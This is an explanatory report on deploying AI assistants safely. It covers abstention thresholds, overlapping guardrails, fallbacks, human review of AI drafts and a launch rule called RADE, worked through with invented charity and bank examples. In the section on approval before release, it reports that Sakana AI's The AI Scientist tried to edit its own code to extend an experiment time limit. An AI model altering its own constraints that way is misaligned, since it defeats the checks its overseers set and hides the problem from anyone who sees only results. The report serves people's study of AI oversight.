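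Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, give an example of a system that answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage, the share of requests it answers, is 60%, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is 0.5%. That meets a maximum risk of 0.6% but not one of 0.2%. With only 30 errors, though, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.7%, so it may exceed even the 0.6% limit.

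Each row below shows hypothetical results for the benefits charity's assistant at a different threshold. The last column shows the error rate among only the answers added since the row above.

| Requests answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 9 | 45% | 0.2% | |
| 6,000 | 30 | 60% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 8,000 | 160 | 80% | 2% | 6.5% |
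| 10,000 | 600 | 100% | 6% | 22% |

Lowering the threshold raises both coverage and selective risk. But selective risk understates how often the extra answers are wrong, because it averages them with the more confident ones. When coverage rises from 60% to 80%, selective risk rises to only 2%, but 6.5% of the added answers are wrong.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of abstention to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to weigh errors against the cost of declining to answer. In its simplest form, the system should answer if:

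**chance of error × loss from an error < loss from using the fallback**

A wrong answer costs the charity's clients $200 on average. In the daytime the fallback is an experienced adviser, with an expected loss of $4, so the assistant should answer only if its chance of error is below 2%. At night people wait, try something else or give up, and lose about $25, so it should answer if that chance is below 12.5%. Of the options in the table, 60% coverage is best in the daytime and 80% at night. Abstaining also makes the assistant worth using in the daytime, which it wasn't when it answered everything. At 60% coverage, its answers lose clients an average of $1 each, less than the adviser's $4.

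The team needs to choose the confidence threshold before the final test. Suppose it instead sorts 1,000 test answers by confidence and sets the threshold just above the most confident wrong one. The answers above the threshold will contain no errors, but only because the team put the threshold there. If 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, even random confidence scores would leave about 47 answers above the threshold on average, with a measured error rate of zero.

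The team can avoid this bias, as it can when choosing between prompts, by measuring the results on requests it has set aside. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on 30% of its prompts, repeated this 100 times with different samples, and found that the risk on other prompts stayed close to the target. Such methods work only if live requests resemble those the team used to set the threshold.

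A more cautious model can also abstain when it should answer. In Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models read passages from court opinions and picked from a list the ruling that each passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the right ruling was missing, so the right response was "none of these". Six general language models picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the questions where the right ruling was listed, compared with less than 8% for each general model.

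Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices when no ruling was right than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the general models, but it abstained unnecessarily more than 660 more times. Counting only those two kinds of mistake, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation does more harm than about five extra look-ups. That seems likely for a court filing, but not for a first search. Demir ran the general models at low reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

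A single confidence threshold can also serve some users worse than others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that one threshold accepts requests in English more often than requests in other languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise selective risk (the error rate among accepted requests), but coverage (the share of requests accepted) is still higher for English. People who write in other languages get the fallback more often, so the team should measure both risk and coverage for each group.

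### Separating text from the authority to act

An assistant can explain refunds without having the power to issue them. The separate check that Abbas and colleagues recommend could be an ordinary program that looks up whether the customer paid, whether the order is recent enough and whether the shop has already refunded it. The program could approve small refunds that pass and send the rest to staff. The shop would not pay a refund unless the request passed these checks, whatever the customer persuaded the model to write.

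This prevents most unauthorised actions, but it takes time to build and slows down some legitimate requests. It fails if the rules have a gap, if the model can reach the payment system some other way, or if staff approve requests without reading them. It also doesn't check what the assistant writes, so the assistant can still tell a customer that a refund is on its way when nobody has approved it. Air Canada was held liable just because its chatbot described a refund policy wrongly, so a promise of money needs checking even when the model can't pay it.

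### How much a second check adds

Teams often combine guardrails and multiply their miss rates. Suppose a feature produces 1,000 wrong answers and each of two checks catches 90% of them. The first check misses 100. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those and 10 get through, or 1%. But if half of the first check's misses also pass the second, 50 get through, or 5%. The second check still catches 90% of all the wrong answers, so testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. The correct calculation is:

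**share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses**

With complete overlap, the second share is 100% and the second check adds nothing.

Language models that check each other's work often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of models that are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove their shared blind spot.

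Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two model checkers that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their misses had been independent. A set of fixed rules and a model checker both missed only 1.3%, close to the prediction for independent checks. A legal assistant may therefore gain more from looking up every citation in a database than from asking a second model whether the citations seem right. A second model can still help. In Demir's test, the number of wrong citations halved when the general model's choice was accepted only if a model like Jev agreed.

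False alarms also accumulate with each added check. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and each check on its own catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. The first check stops 180 wrong answers and blocks 490 good ones. If the second check misses half of the remaining 20 errors, it stops only 10 more. If its false alarms are independent of the first check's, it also blocks another 466 good answers, or about 47 for each error it stops. That may be worthwhile for answers about drug doses, but it is too many for a shopping assistant.

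A team can measure the overlap between its checks by running all of them on the same set of wrong answers and counting the answers that pass every check. It should also run them on a set of good answers and count those that at least one check blocks.

### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on why the system didn't answer. If a dose question leaves out the patient's weight, the assistant can ask for it. If the search found nothing useful, the assistant can offer an ordinary search page. A request that needs approval should go to someone with the authority to give it. Using the same apology in all of these cases doesn't tell the user what to do next.

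A good fallback is available when the user needs it, makes clear that the question hasn't been answered, and gives the user a way to get an answer. If it transfers the user to a person, it should pass on the conversation so that the user doesn't have to start again. It also shouldn't depend on the part that failed, since a second model from the same supplier may fail in the same outage.

Guardrails can stop working too. Abbas and colleagues warn that an overloaded system may keep up by switching off a checker or retrieving fewer documents, which removes protection at the busiest times. The team should decide in advance what happens to an answer the software couldn't check. A note-rewriting tool can reasonably show the draft with a warning, but a dose assistant should withhold the answer and connect the nurse to the pharmacist on call.

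A fallback does harm when it is worse than the answer it replaces. Suppose the charity's assistant receives 1,000 questions on a weekday and answers 60% of them. It sends the other 400 to advisers who can take 250 calls a day, so the queue grows by 150 a day and reaches 750 by Friday evening. People who never used the assistant also have to wait in that queue.

The charity chose 60% coverage because clients could reach an experienced adviser instead, at an expected loss of $4 each. On a busy day, a client who waits for an average adviser loses $21, so the assistant should answer whenever its chance of error is below 10.5%. At 80% coverage, it would answer 200 more questions a day, about 13 of them wrongly, leaving 200 for the advisers. The extra errors would cost clients about $2,600 a day, but sending those 200 people to the queue would cost them $4,200. The charity should therefore accept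 more errors until the queue clears.

Someone who writes that they are thinking of killing themselves can't wait in a queue, and a message saying that the assistant can't discuss the subject may be worse than an imperfect reply. The fallback has to give them a crisis line straight away and connect them to a person if one is available. For requests like this, the team should test the fallback as carefully as the model, including at night and on holidays. The team also needs a plan for switching the whole feature off, when all 1,000 of the charity's questions could go to advisers who can take 250.

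## What human review catches and what it misses

Guardrails send some requests to people, and many teams also have people check the model's answers. How much this review lowers expected harm depends on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers find and correct. Few teams know their catch rate. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studies how education experts correct wrong marks says that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

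### Four arrangements called human review

With *approval before release*, nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it. This can stop an irreversible action such as a bank transfer, but the approver often sees only the finished result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone approving only the results would have had no reason to object.

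*Editing a draft* means that a person corrects the model's text and then adopts it as their own, as a doctor does with a scribe's note. The editor can fix one error and keep the rest. But the draft also influences what the editor thinks about, and the editor can accept it without reading it.

*Spot checks afterwards* cover a sample of outputs that people have already received. They can reveal a recurring fault with little effort, but they come too late for anyone the fault has already harmed. They also often miss rare errors. If one released output in 200 is seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no serious error about 61% of the time.

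An *appeal by the person affected* can expose errors that the company missed, because people know their own circumstances. Air Canada's passenger won his case this way. But people appeal only if they realise something is wrong and have time to contest it. If the benefits charity's assistant wrongly tells a client that they qualify for nothing, the client may never find out, and a client who receives too much has little reason to complain. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the outputs are right.

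### Two studies of AI scribes in clinics

Clinicians usually review an AI scribe's drafts by editing them. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. They found errors rated 4 or 5, which had potential for serious harm, in 19 drafts (5.3%). These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan, and the omission of a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Omissions were the most common type of error and appeared in 18% of drafts, while invented information appeared in 11.5%.

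If the remaining drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error for the physician to correct. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. If those 143 had such errors at the same rate, about eight notes entered patients' records with a potentially serious error. The real number may be lower, because physicians who read a draft carefully and find nothing to correct also leave it unedited. The data doesn't show which of the unedited drafts were read.

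The average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that variation must be due to style. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, yet they reported no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated. So the amount of editing doesn't show whether drafts are good or bad. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in editing over time, which makes more sense, since a physician whose edits suddenly stop may have stopped reading the drafts.

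The 94.7% figure is probably too favourable. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they rated drafts from their own visits. Any error they overlooked is missing from the count, so the study can't show what share of errors they caught.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes, for two months. The table shows changes relative to the physicians without a scribe.

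| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Change in burnout and work environment score (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Change in task load (0 to 400) | −40 | −32 |
| Change in work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies (five-point scale) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

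Of the two scribes tested, only Nabla clearly saved time. The preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, calls the improvements in burnout and workload modest, and they were measured by surveying physicians who knew whether they had a scribe. The physicians said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. These results are reassuring about harm noticed within two months, but they don't show how many inaccuracies ended up in signed notes.

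Saving time also conflicts with safety, because a physician saves the most time by signing notes without reading them. A clinic that counts the full time saving as a benefit therefore shouldn't also assume thorough review, unless it has measured both on the same notes.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason human reviewers miss errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: following wrong advice and overlooking problems the system fails to flag.

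*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the first form in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half of the cases had bad advice, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The training didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

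Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

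Reviewers also miss omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply definitions shown on the screen. These errors weren't omissions, but to catch an omission, a reviewer also has to compare the output with a requirement instead of spotting something odd.

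*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) came closer to testing omissions. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case, but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a team can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

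People also overlook things they rarely encounter. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives drifting attention as the main reason.

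Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more, because a vote misses any target that most people overlook. A team with two reviewers should act when either one objects, and accept more false alarms.

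It is less certain whether the rarity of errors affects people who check text or code as strongly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That suggests vigilance fades quickly, although the 11 tasks came from six people. Beck and colleagues found no such effect, as people checked the last seven suggestions equally well whether the first three were all right or all wrong.

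If errors are harder to catch when they are rare, a better model can lead to worse review. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a new model cuts the share of seriously wrong drafts from 5% to 1%, but reviewers then catch only 50% of them instead of 90%. Out of 1,000 drafts, five serious errors would reach users with either model.

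Time pressure makes all of this worse. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference in review time was probably smaller. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide.

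Reviewers can also miss more errors when rejecting an output takes more effort. Some of the people checking emissions figures had to supply the right number whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. That is still a worse result wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75.

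### People and AI together

Teams that rely on human review assume that a person and a model do better together than either would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense for review, because a reviewer who is worse than the model at a task will have trouble telling its mistakes from its good answers.

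A trial from the same year, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fits that pattern. It compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. In its summary of the evidence, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on written cases, although the model did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks, and other recent work suggests larger gains when physicians have training or when the model is part of a shared workflow.

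The newer trials mostly show that the result depends on how good the advice is and how the software presents it. People can also reject good advice, as Penda's clinical officers did with many valid red alerts.

### How many drafts people can check

Suppose a feature produces 1,000 drafts a week and 50 of them (5%) are seriously wrong. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each draft needs about 33 hours, which is most of a working week. If the reviewer catches 90% of the serious errors, five get through each week, compared with 25 if the reviewer catches half.

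At $60 an hour, the review costs $2,000 a week, or $44 per serious error caught at the higher rate and $80 at the lower one. Either amount is small compared with the $2,500 cost of an uncaught error in the drug-dose example, but far more than the $5 cost of the garbled meeting note.

Suppose the volume doubles to 2,000 drafts, with 100 serious errors, and the team still has one reviewer. The table compares how many errors would reach users if that reviewer still spent two minutes on each draft with how many would if the team added a second reviewer.

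| Arrangement for 2,000 drafts | Errors released at a 90% catch rate | Errors released at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer checks the extra drafts | 10 | 50 |
| One reviewer checks the riskier half, which contains 80 of the errors | 28 | 60 |
| One reviewer checks a random half | 55 | 75 |

The reviewer could instead spend one minute on each draft. If that cut the catch rate from 90% to 50%, 50 errors would get through, ten times as many as before the volume doubled. Spending two minutes on each draft in the riskier half would be much safer, if the team can tell which half that is. Holding back unchecked drafts would let no extra errors through, but the backlog would grow by 1,000 drafts a week.

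A team can also stop producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. The AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which added to the reviewing work. Errors in AI drafts can also slow physicians down, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

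### Does review mainly shift blame?

Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users to keep AI agents safe without giving them the means to do it. Users then take the blame when an agent fails, which makes them "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A pause button doesn't help much if users can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it, yet OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT.

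Trained physicians and advanced programmers missed many errors in the experiments, so a company that gives a reviewer 2,000 drafts a week can predict that errors will get through. When one does, the company can blame the reviewer who approved it. Review can also make a launch look safer than it is. If a team assumes reviewers catch 90% of errors and they actually catch 50%, five times as many errors reach users as the team planned for.

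Imperfect review still prevents harm. In the example, a reviewer who catches only half of the 50 serious errors each week still stops 25. Software also can't catch some errors. If neither the doctor nor the patient described an examination aloud, for example, only they know what happened in it. Passi and Singh themselves think that agents will always need human oversight, but they want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work instead of leaving it to the user alone.

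Both sides can be right, since review can reduce harm and still put the blame on the wrong person. Whatever oversight the law requires, a team should count review as a protection only if the reviewers have a realistic chance of catching errors. They need few enough cases to give each one proper attention, and enough time for the hard ones. A cap on drafts per hour, with a fallback for the overflow, preserves that attention and time when volume rises.

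Reviewers also need to see the evidence. A scribe could show the transcript passage behind each sentence of the note, and list any symptoms or drugs in the transcript that the note leaves out. Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cue helped. And because models often make the same mistakes, a traffic light will sometimes be green for bad advice, which could make a reviewer more likely to accept it.

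Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject drafts. They will reject fewer if they have to justify every rejection, or if rejecting too many makes them miss a target. People also reject less when they have to supply the correction, so rejecting a draft should take one click, and someone else could do the rewriting.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airport security already measures how well its reviewers perform. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects fake images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

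A team can do the same by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, as long as the software prevents those drafts from reaching a user. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The team should plant omissions, such as an allergy deleted from a correct note, as well as inventions, and calculate a separate catch rate for each type and severity of error.

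Planted errors can also improve review. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 test displays with a known T to every 250 real ones raised the share of real targets the students found, without increasing false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit was greater for the one that appeared more often in the tests. Planting misspelled names is therefore unlikely to help reviewers notice missing allergies.

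The improvement seems to come from making errors feel more common. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of test images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the real images but increased false alarms. A catch rate measured with planted errors may therefore hold only while the planting continues.

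How a team asks the question also affects how many errors reviewers miss. When 20% of the cells in both sets of images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous, and the researchers used the test images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. The combined, corrected answers missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A team could ask reviewers how likely a draft is to contain a serious error, and send the doubtful drafts for a second review.

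Measures that are easier to collect are less reliable. In the programming study, reviewers' confidence and visible activity were both poor guides to whether they caught defects. The people who caught a hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, probably because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed one. A team that judged its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the ones who miss defects.

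## A rule for launching or holding back

Once a team has estimated its feature's error rates, the harm from each type of error and the effect of each protection, it still has to decide whether to launch. Abbas and colleagues propose a rule for this called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE). Under this rule, the team picks the option with the highest net benefit among those that keep severe errors under set limits. Each option is a complete arrangement of model, guardrails, fallbacks and reviewers, so the current way of doing the task can be one of them. The rule is theoretical, and Abbas and colleagues haven't tested it on a real product.

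### The formulas

The first formula gives the average cost of a request:

**C = running cost + retry cost + review cost + Σ pₖLₖ**

The second subtracts that cost from the benefit:

**RADE = U − λC**

The third sets the hard limits:

**pₖ ≤ εₖ for every critical type of error k**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Running cost | Average cost of producing the first answer |
| Retry cost | Average cost of trying again when the first answer isn't good enough |
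| Review cost | Average cost of people's time spent checking or taking over |
| k | A type of error, such as a wrong fee or a leaked address |
| pₖ | Probability that a request leads to an error of type k |
| Lₖ | Damage done by one error of type k, in money |
| Σ | Sum over every type of error that the team can defensibly price |
| U | Average benefit per request from correct answers |
| λ | Exchange rate between cost and benefit, which is 1 if both are in dollars |
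| εₖ | Highest probability the team will accept for a critical error of type k |

A wrong answer counts against a system twice. If a correct answer about a bank fee is worth $3 to a customer and a wrong one costs them $60, the wrong answer adds nothing to U and $60 to the damage. A correct answer counts fully towards U even if a person had to supply it, because the review cost already includes that person's time.

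Lₖ should include the damage to everyone the error affects. If a company counted only its own refunds and fines, a feature could look good because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. A payment that only moves money from one party to another cancels out in Lₖ. When a bank refunds a $60 fee by mistake, for example, the customer gains what the bank loses, so the damage is mostly the time somebody spends sorting it out.

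Critical errors include every type that the team can't defensibly price and any priced type that it also wants to limit. A price isn't defensible just because the team can think of a number. By default, Abbas and colleagues would leave a harm unpriced if it falls on people who did not accept the risk or if its price would rest on an assumption. The team checks the limits first. The full rule also limits the average response time, the private data that leaves the permitted boundary, and the computing capacity the system needs.

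Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from benefit because dividing benefit by cost would favour systems that do very little very cheaply. They compare a system that answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request with one that answers 90% correctly at $0.10, where each correct answer is worth $1. Dividing gives the first system a score of 20 (0.20 ÷ 0.01) and the second a score of 9 (0.90 ÷ 0.10). Subtracting gives $0.19 and $0.80 per request, which favours the second system, the one almost any operator would choose.

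A ratio also depends on the baseline the team uses to measure benefit. Suppose users could already get $0.15 of benefit per request from an ordinary search, and the team counts only the benefit beyond that. The ratios become 5 and 7.5, so the ranking reverses. With subtraction, both systems' results fall by $0.15, and the second still leads by $0.61.

### An invented bank assistant

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 questions a month through its app. Staff currently answer them all at $4 each, and the bank has built an assistant that costs $0.05 per answer. A minor error, such as the wrong opening hours, costs a customer $2 on average, and a costly one, such as the wrong overdraft fee, costs $60. Severe errors include telling a fraud victim that it is safe to send the money, or revealing a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The bank can't justify putting a dollar figure on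 those, so it sets a hard limit of 20 a month, the number its staff make. Staff are the right baseline because customers can already reach them.

| Per month | Assistant | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of answering | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Minor errors | 3,400 (3.4%), costing $6,800 | 2,600 (2.6%), costing $5,200 |
| Costly errors | 550 (0.55%), costing $33,000 | 380 (0.38%), costing $22,800 |
| Total cost | $44,800 | $428,000 |
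| Severe errors | 50 | 20 |

Counting only priced costs, the assistant costs $383,200 a month less than the staff. It gives 1,000 fewer correct answers, but each would have to be worth more than $383 to outweigh that saving. All the arrangements considered below give between 96,000 and 98,000 correct answers, so comparing their costs is enough. But the assistant makes two and a half times as many severe errors as the limit allows, so the bank can't launch it without protections, however much it would save.

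Most of the severe errors are in a small part of the work. Sensitive topics, such as fraud, debt and domestic abuse, make up 10% of the questions but account for 48 of the assistant's 50 severe errors and 18 of the staff's 20. The bank considers two protections:

- A filter checks the assistant's answers, stops half of the wrong ones and hands those questions to staff. This leaves 25 severe errors.
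- A router sends 90% of the sensitive questions straight to staff, who make 90% of their usual 18 severe errors on them, or 16.2. The assistant still gets the other 10%, where it makes 4.8 (10% of 48), and it makes 2 more on ordinary questions. The total is 23.

Neither is enough alone. With both in place, the filter halves the assistant's remaining 6.8 severe errors to 3.4. The staff's 16.2 bring the total to 19.6, just under the limit.

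| Severe errors per month | No protection | Filter | Router | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, on routed questions | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Assistant, on sensitive questions | 48 | 24 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Assistant, on ordinary questions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 23 | 19.6 |
| Total monthly cost | $44,800 | $52,100 | $79,300 | $85,900 |

The costs assume that minor and costly errors each occur at the same rate on every topic and that the filter also stops 5% of correct answers. With both protections, staff answer the 9,000 questions from the router and about 6,170 from the filter, which costs about $60,700. The assistant's 91,000 answers cost $4,600, and the remaining minor and costly errors cost $20,600.

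These figures ignore staff errors on the questions the filter hands to them. If staff did as well on those as on similar questions, they would add about 0.3 severe errors, and the total of 19.9 would still be under the limit. RADE therefore favours launching with both protections, which would save the bank about $342,000 a month compared with using staff alone.

### What would change the decision

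The arrangement passes by only 0.4 severe errors a month, so small changes in how well the protections work can reverse the decision. The table shows total severe errors for different versions of the filter and the router.

| Sensitive questions sent to staff | Filter stops 40% of errors | Filter stops 50% | Filter stops 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| 90% | 20.3 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
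| 100% | 19.2 | 19.0 | 18.8 |

The bank can launch with a filter that stops half of the errors only if the router catches at least 83% of the sensitive questions. If the router catches 90%, the filter has to stop at least 44% of the errors. The filter could easily fall short of that if it tends to miss the same questions as the router. For example, both might detect fraud by the word "scam" and miss a customer who writes that a nice man from the bank is helping them move their savings.

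A better filter can also make the router harmful. If the filter stopped more than 62.5% of the errors, the assistant would make fewer severe errors on sensitive questions than the 18 staff make, so sending those questions to staff would add severe errors. With a filter that stopped 75%, the assistant would make 12.5 severe errors a month without the router, but the total with the router would be 17.9. A bank might never check this, because it seems natural to leave sensitive questions to people.

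The prices matter much less. The unprotected assistant would become more expensive than the staff only if a costly error cost more than $2,300 instead of $60. With both protections, the bank would have fewer costly errors than it has now, so a higher price per error would only strengthen the case for launching. The bank would therefore gain little by debating whether the average wrong fee costs $50 or $70.

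The bank would learn more from a better estimate of the 50 monthly severe errors. If that figure came from 10 severe errors in 20,000 graded answers, the true number could plausibly be from 24 to 92 a month. With both protections in place, the total would be between about 17.8 and 22.5, so the bank can't be sure whether it meets the limit.

The result also depends on the limit. At 25 a month, the filter alone would be enough, and the bank would save another $34,000. At 15, no arrangement in the example would pass, including the current staff. The bank then couldn't use RADE to choose, but would still have to serve its customers. It would make sense to choose the arrangement with the fewest severe errors and keep looking for a better one.

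### Whether a limit puts a price on severe harm

Critics can object that hard limits only hide the price the bank puts on preventing harm. By choosing both protections over the filter alone, the bank pays about $34,000 a month to prevent 5.4 severe errors, or roughly $6,250 each, so it acts as though preventing one is worth at least that much. On this view, the bank should admit that it is trading money against harm and choose the price openly.

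The arithmetic is right, but the figure depends on the bank's available alternatives, so it doesn't measure how the bank values the harm. If the bank had neither the filter nor the router, the same limit would make it reject the assistant and keep its staff. It would then spend $383,200 to prevent 30 severe errors, or about $12,800 each, even though the victims would be the same.

Putting a price on severe errors could also justify launching the unprotected assistant, which the limit rules out. If the bank priced a severe error at $10,000, the assistant's 30 extra severe errors would count as $300,000, less than the $383,200 it saves, so the bank would choose it over the staff. The bank would keep the savings while harming customers who never agreed to the exchange. Abbas and colleagues treat the limit as a restriction on what the operator may do, so it applies even when breaking it would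 be profitable.

The critics still have a good point about consistency. If the bank could prevent severe errors for $500 each by calling back customers who make unusual payments, spending $6,250 to prevent each one in the app would be a poor use of its money. Working out the implied price helps the bank notice this. A very low implied price means that the bank could prevent more severe errors cheaply and has probably set the limit too high.

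A more serious flaw is that RADE ignores severe errors once they are below the limit. If one arrangement produced 19 severe errors a month and another produced five but cost a dollar more, RADE would select the one with 19.

The same thing happens in the bank example. Suppose a second staff member could check each of the 9,000 routed answers for $4 and catch half the severe errors in them. This would cost $36,000 a month and reduce the total from 19.6 to 11.5. Under RADE, the bank would reject the check because it already meets the limit and the check would cost far more than the priced errors it prevents.

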